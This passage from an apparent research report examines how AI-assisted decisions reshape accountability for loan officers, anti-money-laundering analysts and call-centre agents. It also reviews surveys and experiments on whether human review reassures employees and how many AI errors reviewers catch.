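The officers had little chance to discover that their explanations were failing. Most customers apply for a loan only once or a few times over several years, and few of them argued with a banker. Mayer and colleagues make this point by comparing the bank with a plant-breeding company where an AI system had taken over seed sorting. At first the seed sorters also gave explanations that could be wrong. They told the company's supply chain managers that a batch had failed because of its colour, whether or not that was the system's reason. But the managers had to decide which country to send each batch to, and they kept asking questions that "colour" did not answer. So the sorters studied the system's images until they could say what a pattern meant for the crop. The two groups began to meet weekly, and the managers came to rely on the sorters more than before.

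Recruiters at a consumer goods company did the opposite of masking. When an AI system took over the screening of job candidates, they displayed its scores and graphs as objective facts. Senior managers had never thought much of the recruiters' judgement, so the recruiters had no reputation as experts to protect.

Research on felt accountability would predict much of this, because it suggests that people adapt to the audience they expect to judge them. The loan officers' customers wanted an expert and seldom challenged them, so the officers were probably not unusually dishonest. A bank should probably expect some masking when it gives its staff decisions they cannot explain and customers they will rarely see again.

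### Veterans and newcomers

Strich and colleagues found that some officers at the bank did not feel exposed, and that officers' attitudes depended on whether they had made loan decisions before the system arrived.

Longer-serving loan staff felt demoted. Several had seen themselves as problem solvers who helped families build houses, and one now felt like a "data entry assistant". They tried to compensate by advising customers on other products, or by stressing how much better they understood lending than their new colleagues.

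Those colleagues came from the reception desk or were new to banking, and they could work as loan officers only because the system made the decisions. They were happy to leave the responsibility to it too. One said that because the system decides, "you can't actually make mistakes". Another liked being able to show a customer the refusal on the screen because it spared her a long discussion. But some newcomers admitted that when a customer pressed for reasons, they could not give convincing ones.

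Accountability-authority asymmetry therefore describes an employee's position, and people in the same position can feel quite differently about it. Like the veterans, the newcomers answered to customers for decisions they had not made, but they had never had the authority to make them and did not miss it. This difference might also explain why the newcomers in the earlier paper showed customers the system's refusal, while the later paper reports that officers concealed it. Concealing it is mostly useful to people who have a reputation as experts to lose. The later paper does not divide the officers by experience, so this explanation is a guess.

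Some veteran officers quietly took back part of their authority by working out which entries the system did not check and changing them. One explained that if a customer had lived in Germany for one year and he entered two, a red decision might turn green. The vendor noticed and added software to detect such patterns. Its former chief executive said that the company tolerated some of this and usually did nothing about a single officer, but responded when it found a cluster in one branch. He added that the bank, not the vendor, would bear the losses.

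This leaves the officer worse off. Previously, he could approve a doubtful loan openly, and if the customer defaulted, he had made a judgement that his job allowed. Now he can approve it only by entering something false. If the customer defaults, he is responsible in every sense, because he knew what he was doing, he caused the approval and his employer has a clear reason to punish him.

The veterans may also have been wrong about the customers they wanted to help. Strich and colleagues report that default rates fell and profits rose after the system took over. Management had blamed the earlier losses on inconsistent personal judgements, and officers had sometimes approved a loan partly because they had known the customer for years. An officer's claim that a refusal makes no sense is good evidence that he cannot explain it to the customer, but much weaker evidence that the system is wrong.

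### Banks that leave loan staff a say

The German bank is an extreme case. Lenders in the HIIG study usually involve several people at different stages, and these people often intervene in the process instead of just watching the results. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when researchers encouraged them to question an AI system's recommendations than when they accepted the recommendations automatically.

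Staff with that kind of authority may be less eager for explanations than the bankers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed. In an experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and decided on real loans of $10,000 with the help of an AI system's predictions. When an explanation revealed that the system marked down women or people who were not white, participants were more likely to override it, even though its recommendation was more profitable. But when their own bonus depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They were more willing to look at explanations that seemed purely financial.

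These participants did not work for a bank, so the experiment suggests a motive but does not show how common it is among bank staff. The motive makes sense, though. An explanation only helps a banker who cannot change the outcome deal with the customer, but it may oblige a reviewer who can change it to act against her own interest. If a bank pays its analysts by how well their loans perform, they might prefer not to know how the model treats parental benefit.

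### Closing an alert or passing it on

Anti-money-laundering analysts have the kind of authority that the German loan officers lost, at least over the cases that reach them. When a monitoring system flags a customer or a payment, the analyst must quickly decide whether the case has an innocent explanation, needs deeper investigation or should be reported as suspicious, according to *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs (2026)*.

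The two mistakes an analyst can make have very different consequences for her. If she closes an alert and the customer turns out to be a criminal, investigators may find her name on the decision years later. In the UK she could in theory go to prison for not reporting it. If she escalates an alert about an innocent customer, a colleague loses some time, and the customer may wait for a payment or lose an account. The analyst may never hear about it. The customer may not learn the reason either, because UK law restricts what bank staff can say about reports of suspected money laundering. An employer may object if she escalates so many alerts that they clog the queue, but that is a complaint about her productivity.

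A little arithmetic shows how far this could push her. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is genuine, *C* the personal cost to the analyst of wrongly closing it and *E* the personal cost of wrongly escalating it. Closing the alert exposes her to an expected cost of *pC*, and escalating it to (1 − *p*)*E*. Escalating is the safer choice for her whenever *p* is greater than *E* / (*C* + *E*). If the two mistakes were equally bad for her, she would escalate alerts that were more likely than not to be genuine. If she thinks a wrong closure is 50 times worse, the threshold falls to 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. She would then escalate an alert that she considered 95 per cent likely to be innocent. (The factor of 50 is only an illustration, and no study seems to have measured the real one.)

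An AI system's risk rating changes both how likely the analyst thinks it is that an alert is genuine and how bad a mistake would look. If she closes an alert that the system rated as low risk, she can point to the rating when somebody asks why. If she closes one rated as high risk, she has overruled a warning, and the malpractice experiments suggest that people judge this harshly. She therefore has a reason to follow the rating in either case, but especially when it is high.

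For *Rethinking Experts' Perceptions in Money Laundering Risk Assessment*, Ogbeide, Thomson and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,497 people who assess money-laundering risk and then interviewed nine. The experts often relied heavily on their organisation's framework for responding to risk, sometimes instead of their own judgement. Fear of repercussions for judging independently was one influence on their assessments. The study concerns frameworks in general, not AI systems, but an AI risk score that the employer has approved would probably become part of such a framework, and staff would have the same fear about departing from it.

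### Alerts that nobody sees, and customers who lose accounts

Analysts can answer only for the alerts that reach them, and other people decide which ones do. For *Banks as security actors*, Bosma (2022) spent three months observing work at a major Dutch bank and interviewed people in the financial crime sector in the Netherlands and the UK. Bosma describes banks constantly adjusting the settings of their monitoring systems and experimenting with machine learning, because the rules require them to detect terrorist financing but don't specify what it looks like. A small change in a setting can remove a whole class of payments from the analysts' queue, and no one's name is recorded on any individual file.

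Regulators and banks disagreed about whether banks could feasibly detect terrorist financing. At a meeting in the Dutch parliament in 2017, the central bank complained that banks had not tailored their monitoring systems well enough to detect it. The banks' trade association replied that detection was extremely difficult without concrete leads, because the sums were usually small and hardly stood out. A bank analyst therefore has reason to worry about being judged by a standard that her own industry considers close to impossible.

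Caution also has a downside for the public. Bosma notes that regulatory pressure, compliance costs and fear for their reputation have led banks to drop whole groups of customers they consider risky, including charities. Banks face the same lopsided incentives as the analyst, since a regulator may fine them for keeping a criminal as a customer but seldom for dropping a charity.

*Accountability in anti-money laundering (2022)*, a case study of bank employees in Finland, found that knowing the customer was among the most important factors in preventing money laundering. The study is not about AI, but it suggests a difficulty for analysts who work through alerts at a desk, because they have only the customer's file and, increasingly, an AI system's account of it. A branch employee who knows that a customer has just sold a boat, for example, can immediately explain a large deposit.

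### When the AI system writes the case

*Detection, Attribution, Narration (2026)* describes a system that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money, and uses a language model to explain each alert. Three full-time analysts used it in live work for a month. Its yield rate, roughly the proportion of alerts that were not false alarms, was over 89 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for the older rule-based system. The analysts said the written explanations made sorting alerts less tiring and drew their attention to "specific non-financial red flags that we may not typically monitor".

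That help also makes it riskier for an analyst to disagree. Before, she could close an alert about an odd payment with a note that it looked harmless. Now the file also contains a fluent list of reasons for suspicion, some of which she would not have thought of. If she closes the alert and is wrong, someone could use the list to argue that she had reasonable grounds to report the payment.

The analysts said they could also avoid the choice when the behaviour looked risky but little money had moved. Instead of dismissing the alert, they could keep the account under observation, typically for a few weeks. The developers present this as an early warning, and it may well catch money mules before they do much harm. It also means that nobody has to sign off on a dismissal that might later look careless.

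In *Co-Investigator AI (2025)*, six experienced investigators at a financial technology company rated AI-written drafts of suspicious activity reports. On average, they scored the drafts 70 per cent for completeness and 61 per cent for how much time they would save. The investigator has to supply whatever is missing, and an authority will direct any questions about it to her.

Both evaluations come from the systems' developers, and their results concern effort and quality. No published interview study seems to ask money-laundering analysts whom they would hold responsible if an AI system misjudged an alert. There is even less evidence on fraud and sanctions analysts. Fraud analysts may face a more even balance of risks, because customers complain both when their card is wrongly blocked and when they lose their savings to fraud. This is an inference from how the work is organised, and nobody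 appears to have tested it.

### Call-centre agents and the systems that score them

The main survey of call-centre workers, *AI in contact centers* (Doellgast, O'Brady and colleagues, 2023), covered nearly 3,000 US members of the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union. According to the CWA, most of them felt that AI tools had sped up their work, increased stress and expanded monitoring and the resulting discipline, without improving customer service. In a statement to the US Senate on behalf of the union, Salaam said that call-centre technology also takes away workers' discretion to respond to customers' needs.

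The union campaigns for legal limits on AI at work, so it has an interest in such findings. However, a CWA factsheet on the same survey also reports that some AI tools improve the job by complementing agents' skills, which a purely partisan account would have left out. The greater difficulty is that these findings describe job quality and don't show whom agents consider responsible for a wrong answer.

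AI systems in call centres often assess agents as well as assist them, which the bankers and compliance analysts did not mention. Cracked Labs' *Data at Work*, a review of European research and of the software on the market, describes systems that use personal data to monitor and control almost every part of the work. Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* found that employers used automated assessments of calls in two ways. Some used them only for coaching, so agents could follow the suggestions that made sense and ignore the rest. Others fed them directly into performance evaluations, which tended to lose the context of the call and could be arbitrary.

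An error by the AI system can lower an agent's score even if the customer got perfect service. According to the union CWA, Jeanna Schow, who had 23 years' experience of call-centre technology at the telecoms company Lumen, told US senators about monitoring tools that were biased against workers because they failed to recognise certain pronunciations and styles of speech. This is one person's testimony, and the union arranged for her to give it, but the fault she describes is a familiar one in speech recognition.

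### Who loses marks for a wrong suggestion?

The more common worry is probably that a suggested reply is wrong. For example, an AI system might propose an answer about a blocked card, which the agent sends to a customer who follows it and loses money. No available study traces what happens to the agent afterwards.

The way call centres keep records gives some idea of how support staff might see their responsibility. An AI-suggested reply goes out under the agent's name, so a complaint, low rating or repeat call would normally count against her. To assign the mistake correctly, the employer would have to record which words came from the system and check that record before marking her down. If the employer also tracks how often agents accept suggestions, she could be marked down either for sending a bad answer or for taking the time to write a better one.

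An agent who takes over from a chatbot may be worse off, because she did not see the mistake being made. The customer arrives misinformed and angry, and may rate the whole experience on a form that asks only about the agent. The Air Canada representative who admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading had to deal with this kind of error, although nothing in the ruling suggests that the airline punished anyone for it. This account relies on inference because there is hardly any evidence from agents themselves.

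Call-centre workers seem to have firm views about who is responsible for their working conditions. In *Decentering Tech in the Datafied Work*, Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 telecoms call-centre workers in the UK and Greece. The workers had serious concerns about new technology, but they tended to "see through" it to the company's culture, its business model and their relationships with managers. This fits the Partnership on AI's finding that the same kind of assessment can be helpful advice in one firm and a disciplinary tool in another. Participants in the lending experiments responded on a slider, so they could not give an answer like the call-centre workers'.

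### Deciding, explaining and taking the penalty

In German banks, one person used to make the loan decision, explain it and answer to the employer for it. AI systems have separated these tasks in different ways in different places.

| Employee | Who decides | Who explains to the customer | Who risks a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer at the German bank | The AI system | The officer, often with an invented reason | The officer, if he falsifies an entry |
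| US bankers interviewed by Lee and colleagues | The AI system | The banker, with little information | Unclear; the bankers quoted mention no discipline |
| Money-laundering analyst | The analyst, for alerts that the system raises | Often nobody | The analyst, mainly for closing an alert wrongly |
| Call-centre agent with suggested replies | The agent, under time pressure | The agent | Probably the agent, but there is no direct evidence |
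| Call-centre agent whom an AI system scores | The system, or a manager who uses its score | The agent, who may not know the score | The agent |

The loan officers have to face the customer but run little risk over the decision itself, and they mainly fear looking useless. The money-laundering analysts rarely face the customer but could suffer badly for a wrong decision. Both groups have reasons to go along with the AI system. A bank surveying them would need to ask to whom they feel accountable and for what, because both groups could give the same answer if asked only whether they "feel accountable", and the bank would learn very little.

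The analyst at the invented bank has both problems to some degree. Like the compliance analyst, she can override the score but would have to defend herself if she did. She also signs reasons she did not write, as the loan officers do, although a colleague at the front desk has to read them out.

None of these employees could easily ask the people who knew how the system worked. The newcomers at the German bank came closest, because the vendor offered loan officers a live chat and video calls. They used this support often, even with a customer in the room. One liked not having to tell her colleagues that she didn't know the answer.

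## Does human review reassure employees?

Human review probably reassures some of the people who depend on an AI-assisted decision, but there is little evidence that it reassures the employee doing the review. In surveys, large majorities say they would trust an AI system more if a person could correct it. Experimental results are more mixed. Participants found a process fairer when a person made the final decision, but not when a person only supervised the AI. Hardly any research covers employees such as an account manager who turns down an overdraft because a colleague signed an earlier refusal.

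### What people say would make them trust AI

The largest survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, which helped to fund it. The researchers questioned 48,340 people, 32,352 of whom had jobs, in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Each country's sample broadly matched its adult population by age, gender and region.

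Respondents considered generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in human resources or AI in general. Eighty-four per cent agreed that they would trust the AI more if a person could correct, override or challenge its output.

Respondents also agreed with nearly every other safeguard on the list. Support was 86 per cent for a right to keep one's data out of the system, 84 per cent for monitoring its accuracy and 82 per cent for making clear who is accountable if something goes wrong. It was noticeably lower only for a check by an independent third party, at 74 per cent. Few people object to a safeguard that requires nothing of them, so the answers cannot show that human review matters more than the others. The question also described a power to intervene, which a system could provide even if nobody ever used it.

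Demand for such safeguards seems to be growing. In the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, the share of people who said these safeguards would increase their trust rose from 72 to 80 per cent, while trust in AI fell in most of those countries.

Employed respondents also chose the balance between people and AI they thought best for management decisions such as hiring, promotions and pay rises. Forty-five per cent wanted the decision to be three-quarters human and one-quarter AI, 29 per cent preferred an even split and 14 per cent wanted no AI at all. Another 12 per cent would give AI the larger share. These preferences are hard to turn into a procedure. If an analyst has the final say on every file but agrees with the AI's score 95 per cent of the time, the human share of the decisions could be put at almost any percentage.

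### Unchecked and hidden use

The same survey gives employees some reason to doubt that a colleague has checked a piece of work. Two-thirds admitted they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it, although this includes 24 per cent who said they rarely did so. Fifty-six per cent had made mistakes because of AI, and only about half said they regularly engaged critically with what it gave them. Cawley (2026) reported in *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* that barely any workers verify the information they get from AI.

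Many employees also hide their use of AI. In the Melbourne survey, 57 per cent had presented AI-generated content as their own or avoided revealing that they had used it. Gillespie and colleagues think the real figures may be higher, because people tend to give answers that make them look good.

When employees hide their use of AI, their signatures are weaker evidence that they reviewed the work themselves. An account manager may assume that an analyst weighed the payslips herself, when she pasted in a chatbot's summary of them. Many employees probably suspect that this happens, since 63 per cent had seen or heard of others using AI inappropriately. The survey did not measure whether this had made them trust their colleagues' checks less.

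Other employees may not know that any review takes place, in which case it cannot reassure them. Among staff in advanced economies whose organisations use AI, only 55 per cent said that somebody was accountable for overseeing it, compared with 72 per cent in emerging economies. Some of the rest may have been unaware of oversight that did exist.

Reassuring employees could also make them less careful when using AI. In Gillespie and colleagues' statistical model, employees who trusted AI more engaged with it less critically, but the survey cannot show that trust was the cause. If it was, then when a bank advertises its human review, staff later in the process might stop looking for mistakes.

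### Who should answer for an error?

Kocot, Soboń and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 325 employees in Poland more directly about responsibility. They distributed the questionnaire through professional networks in 2025, so the respondents do not represent all Polish employees. The percentages below combine "rather" and "definitely" answers.

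| Statement | Yes | No opinion | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person supervising an AI system should be responsible for its wrong decisions | 69% | 14% | 17% |
| Organisations should disclose how far they use algorithms in decisions | 71% | 17% | 12% |
| Trust in AI is higher when there are audits of the algorithm | 39% | 45% | 16% |
| My organisation provides training on the ethical use of AI | 32% | 23% | 45% |

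Employees were much more likely to agree that a supervising person should answer for the AI's mistakes than that audits would increase trust in it. Kocot and colleagues suggest that many respondents had no experience of audits, which would explain why almost half had no opinion on them. The idea of a person answering for mistakes is more familiar than that of an audit.

The 69 per cent agreement is good for employees who rely on reviewed work but bad for the reviewers. The statement did not specify whether the supervising person was a senior manager or an analyst with forty files a day, and respondents who pictured somebody else in that role may have found it easy to accept. The published results do not show whether people who supervise AI systems agreed as often. The survey also had no question on whether having a responsible supervisor would make anyone trust the system more.

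Newer surveys tend to be shorter and commercially sponsored. O'Bannon (2026), in *Workplace Trust in AI*, reports that 97 per cent of more than 1,000 US workers turn to human judgement before AI. The sponsor, Resume Now, sells an AI tool for writing CVs. The 97 per cent includes people who rely on their own judgement as well as those who ask a colleague or manager, so it is weak evidence about human review. Human Resources Director's *No AI takeover* (2026) includes the comment that workers appear to be keeping "responsibility and accountability with themselves". That may be right, but it is inferred from where people look first for an answer. Hale (2026), in *Many companies are struggling to fully trust AI at work*, reports that trust is a particular problem when no human is involved, but this refers to companies' trust, which may differ from that of their staff.

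### A refused loan with and without a reviewer

Unlike these surveys, experiments can test the effect of human review by showing some people a process that includes it and others the same process without it. Most measure perceived fairness rather than reassurance. Researchers care about perceived fairness partly because it may affect whether people accept and comply with a decision, as *Fair governance with humans and machines* argues about government.

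*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) uses a case very like the one at the invented bank. The researchers analysed answers from 267 people recruited online, who read about Kim, a customer who applied for a loan on a bank's website and was refused a few hours later. Some participants read that an AI system had decided alone, and others read that a bank employee oversaw the decision if the system was not confident about it. The researchers also varied whether Kim received an explanation, whether Kim could contest the refusal, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

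Oversight by a bank employee made no difference to how fair participants considered the procedure. The data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one, which is evidence against an effect rather than just a failure to find one. In an unplanned analysis, participants thought the process slightly less consistent and slightly more biased when a person was involved. Whether the loan was for a house or a holiday made no significant difference either.

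A right to contest the refusal made the procedure seem fairer. It accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in ratings, after allowing for the other differences between the scenarios. Some participants read that Kim could raise objections and add information, and that the person or system that made the first decision would reconsider it. Others read that a new person would decide using the original information. Both options improved the ratings by about the same amount, so participants seem to have valued the chance to object, whether or not a new person heard the objection.

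*Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making (2020)* also found no significant benefit from human supervision, even though a person supervised every decision the algorithm made.

### When a person makes the final decision

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) found a large effect in a later experiment, reported in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. Their scenarios described a city that uses AI to look for illegal holiday lets. In half of them, the AI system assessed a reported address, and its result determined whether the owner received a warning letter. In the other half, a civil servant considered the system's result and decided whether to send the letter.

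The 223 participants, again recruited online, rated the process about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale when the civil servant decided. They also rated the decision-maker as more able and more benevolent. Whether a person was involved explained about 32 per cent of the variation in the ability ratings and 18 per cent in the benevolence ratings. Even with the civil servant, though, the average benevolence rating was slightly below the middle of the scale.

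Yurrita and colleagues suggest that the person's role explains why this result differs from the earlier ones. In the loan experiment, the AI system decided and the employee watched for mistakes, whereas in the housing experiment the civil servant decided with advice from the AI system. If they are right, a bank would reassure people more by having an analyst decide each amber file than by having someone monitor a system that makes the decisions.

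This is plausible, but nobody seems to have compared the two roles in the same case. The experiments also involved different decisions, a warning letter from the city and a refused loan, and people may expect more human judgement from a public authority than from a bank.

Participants also knew only what the researchers told them about the review. A bank whose analysts agreed with nearly every score could describe its process in the same words, and people might feel just as reassured. Green (2022) warns in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that ineffective oversight can create a false sense of security.

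### Employees who are themselves the subject of the decision

Few of these experiments recruited employees. *The impact of using algorithms for managerial decisions* (Nagtegaal, 2021) is an exception. It reports two survey experiments in which 109 Dutch public employees judged how fair it would be for their managers to use algorithms in decisions about staff.

Yurrita and colleagues summarize mixed results. For simple decisions, combining a person with an algorithm could make the procedure seem fairer. For complex decisions, employees preferred the combination only when they saw it side by side with the alternative. The preference disappeared when separate groups each judged a single arrangement. This matters for employers because staff rarely get to compare one process with another.

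Human review may still help for reasons of dignity. Professor Choi, quoted in a June 2026 article by Human Resources Online, argues that it preserves "the sense that consequential decisions about people are ultimately made by people". Choi predicts that staff will find AI much less dehumanising if it only assists and has little influence on the result, but a call-centre agent whose manager signs off an automated score every month might not notice much difference.

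### Being able to change the result

The employee who checks the AI system's output is in a different position because she can change it. In the best-known research on this, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), people were more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. The size of the adjustment allowed made little difference, which suggests that people want some control but not necessarily much. Similarly, the drone overseers needed only two options to feel responsible.

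Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested the idea again with 292 people. For each prediction, participants chose between a recommendation from an algorithm and an equally accurate one from another participant. They chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time. When they could monitor and adjust the recommendation instead of just accepting it, they chose the algorithm more often, by 7 percentage points.

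Control seems to make people more willing to use an algorithm, but the gain in this experiment was modest, and most participants preferred the algorithm anyway. Participants' adjustments also made the final predictions less accurate. Sele and Chugunova call a human in the loop "not a silver bullet" and say the balance between acceptance and accuracy will depend on the setting.

People can be willing to use an algorithm without feeling safe when it goes wrong. These participants were not going to be questioned about a customer four months later. An analyst who can change a result is also answerable for it, so the power that makes her willing to work with the system may worry her when a complaint arrives.

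More direct evidence on reviewers' confidence comes from an experiment in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making (2026)*. Participants decided whether to grant parole without AI, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus an explanation of how fair it was. Their confidence did not differ significantly between these conditions, averaging 16.60, 16.36 and 16.46 respectively.

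The researchers point out that this appears to contradict earlier studies, in which people felt more confident with unexplained AI advice. The sample was small (48 people, judging by the reported statistics), so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The researchers also asked about confidence in the decision, and an analyst can be fairly sure a refusal is right but still dread having to defend it.

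### Why reviewers may feel exposed

No study seems to have asked bank or support staff whether reviewing the AI's output makes them feel safer. It may often not reassure those who know how other people assign blame. Mock jurors judged radiologists harshly for missing something the AI had found, and anti-money-laundering analysts have a lot to lose if they close the wrong alert.

Reviewers also seem to want somebody to check their work. In the experiment with ALEX-3, the "AI employee", nearly every manager asked for a further review when it was free. Some may have thought that two checks would find more errors than one. But fewer would have asked if being able to correct the documents had been enough to reassure them.

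Reviewers may still prefer to have a say. The veteran loan officers at the German bank felt demoted when they lost theirs. An experienced analyst might well prefer reviewing decisions, despite the worry, to reading out refusals she could not change.

### Four possible sources of reassurance

People may feel reassured because they believe a reviewer will catch errors. The housing experiment gives this idea some support. Participants who thought the decision-maker more able also thought the process fairer, and perceived ability could statistically account for the whole effect of adding a civil servant. Perceived integrity could also do so, which means the two explanations must overlap. Participants may have had a better general impression of a process that involved a person. The researchers did not ask how many errors participants expected the civil servant to find.

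Having somebody to appeal to may also help. The loan experiment supports this more strongly, because the researchers directly varied the right to contest. But even when Kim could object and add information, participants tended to disagree that Kim had been able to express a view during the process. For front-desk staff, an appeal route would probably be more useful than an earlier review they had no part in, because they could offer it to the customer. The adviser in HIIG's study who learned that a caseworker could process parental-leave applications manually had found such a route.

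A sense of control may reassure the analyst, but not the account manager, who never sees the score and so has no control over it. The forecasting experiments tested control directly, but they measured whether people would use an algorithm, not whether they worried about the consequences.

The remaining possibility is that employees feel safer because somebody else would have to answer for a mistake. The answers from Poland and the 82 per cent in the Melbourne survey who wanted clear accountability are consistent with this, but no experiment here isolated it. Unlike the other three possibilities, this one implies that review moves the worry from one employee to another. The analyst and the account manager both benefit if a review catches more errors, but not if the account manager feels safe only because the analyst's name is on the file.

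Trust in the employer may matter more than any of these. In Gillespie and colleagues' model, the strongest predictor of trust in AI was a combination of confidence in the institutions that use it and a belief that existing laws are adequate, which was several times stronger than knowledge of AI. This is a correlation across the general public, but it fits what researchers heard from call-centre workers in the UK and Greece, who focused less on the technology than on how their company treated them. Staff who think their bank looks for scapegoats may see a new review step as a way to find them.

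### The employee whom nobody has asked

Even studies that recruit people with jobs mostly do not ask them to respond as employees affected by an AI-assisted decision. Gescher (2023), in *The Human Touch in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Decision-Making*, asked 797 employees how fair they found three ways of combining people and AI in management decisions. The Decision Lab's *Human Resources, Non-Human Decisions* describes studies by Gieselmann and colleagues in which 2,025 people with management experience judged whether to use AI tools that their business might adopt.

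The account manager has to decide how far to rely on a refusal signed by a colleague she may have worked with for years. She probably knows how busy the team is and whether its members read their files. Strangers who read a paragraph about Kim know none of this, so their answers could overstate or understate how much a signature reassures her.

A simple experiment could test whether human review reassures employees. Researchers could give bank staff the same file on a refused customer, with a note that an AI system had decided alone, that a colleague had checked the AI's decision, or that a colleague had decided with the AI's advice. They could then ask the staff how willing they were to act on the refusal and who would be accountable if it was wrong. Some of the notes should also include how long the colleague had spent on the file.

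## How often does human review catch AI errors?

In recent experiments, reviewers typically caught between a third and a half of an AI system's errors, and caught more only when the errors were easy to see. Because they also rejected some correct outputs, review can make decisions more accurate when the system is often wrong but less accurate when it is rarely wrong.

### Two forms of automation bias

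Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the system did not flag. The analyst who refused the loan made an error of commission because she accepted a score that was too low. Overlooking a forged payslip because the model did not flag it would have been an error of omission.

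Reviewers who look only at what a system flags cannot correct the errors it misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the main US food-aid programme, estimates how many jurisdictions could cut their payment errors to a target level. Even if the AI flagged every error it was able to detect, only 21 would reach the target if staff reviewed just the flagged cases, compared with 27 if they also carried out ordinary reviews. The exact numbers depend on the simulation's assumed rates, but the gap arises because the AI cannot detect some kinds of error, however good it is at finding others.

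### Rare errors, little time and fluent text

People are worse at finding rare things. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) includes a study in which people who label data missed more than half of the targets when only 10 per cent of the items contained one. When targets were more common, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. An analyst reviewing a model that is wrong in 1 per cent of files is looking for something much rarer than the targets in that 10 per cent condition.

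A run of good results also gives people a reason to stop checking. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said they checked a system's work at first but became "mindless" once it seemed to be doing a good job. This is often sensible, since nobody has time to check everything, but reviewers can't tell in advance which file will contain an error.

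Time pressure makes people skip checks they would otherwise make. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review of research in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people were especially likely to accept automated advice unchecked when they had a lot to attend to. The loan analyst's target of forty files in an eight-hour day leaves her an average of at most 12 minutes for each.

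Fluent text lacks some of the clues that reviewers used to rely on. A clumsy or half-finished memo suggests that its author was in a hurry, but a language model writes just as smoothly when it is wrong. In the Miami Herald's *Managers are fixing AI's mistakes more than anyone else, new survey finds*, Kirill Meshyk, who manages AI data collection at Unidata, describes the typical error as "correct-looking but false". Reviewers can also miss omissions when a summary reads as complete.

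According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations of an AI system's output can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. If the model lists "low income" as a reason, an analyst can compare that with a payslip in seconds, but she has to read to page nine of the file to discover that the income is only temporarily low.

### Green's critique and what later tests found

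Green's warning about a false sense of security was part of a wider 2022 critique of policies that rely on people to make government algorithms safe.

*Man and machine* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen. People who saw an algorithm's recommendations made more accurate predictions than people who did not, but they were still significantly less accurate than the algorithm.

Later research mostly supports Green. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. This is a demanding comparison, because a team can do better than an unaided person and still do worse than the AI alone. But it is the right one for a bank deciding whether to add a reviewer to a system that already outperforms its staff.

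### Checking car prices, company reports and code

Few experiments seem to have measured how many AI errors bank staff catch. The managers in the ALEX-3 experiment missed more than half of the planted errors. Other recent experiments have tested people on tasks involving used cars, company reports, computer code and teaching videos.

Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. Each person saw 16 listings, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Three car experts had determined the right answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right on three-quarters of them.

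Participants overrode about 39 per cent of the wrong advice and 28 per cent of the correct advice. Because correct advice was three times as common, they introduced more than twice as many errors as they corrected. Their final accuracy was between 62 and 67 per cent, depending on how the researchers presented the advice, whereas accepting all of it would have given 75 per cent.

Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone. They agreed with the AI more often, whether or not it was right. They followed 75 per cent of the correct advice instead of 70, but overrode only 36 per cent of the wrong advice instead of 42. Written explanations also made people follow more of the correct advice, without clearly changing how many errors they caught. A bank that puts more of the model's reasoning on the screen might therefore get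 more agreement from its analysts without getting better checks. (The researchers excluded professional car dealers and appraisers, who would presumably have caught more.)

In the task closest to compliance work, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025, *Bias in the Loop*) showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers wrote these figures themselves and based the errors on those that language models had made in earlier work.

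Participants caught 82 per cent of simple slips, such as confused digits, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of figures that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. If the four errors used to score them were one of each type, the published averages imply that participants also rejected about a third of the correct figures. Most of these wrong rejections came from one table that required specialist knowledge, where only 21 per cent of participants recognised that the figure was right.

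Participants who had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected an AI suggestion rejected fewer suggestions and missed more errors. Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would do the same if rejecting an AI recommendation meant extra paperwork. That seems likely, and many banks would have good reasons to want that paperwork. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, though it was only 75 pence.

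Dissanayake and colleagues studied 36 people who used an AI coding agent to write short programs. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39 per cent. In 79 per cent of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

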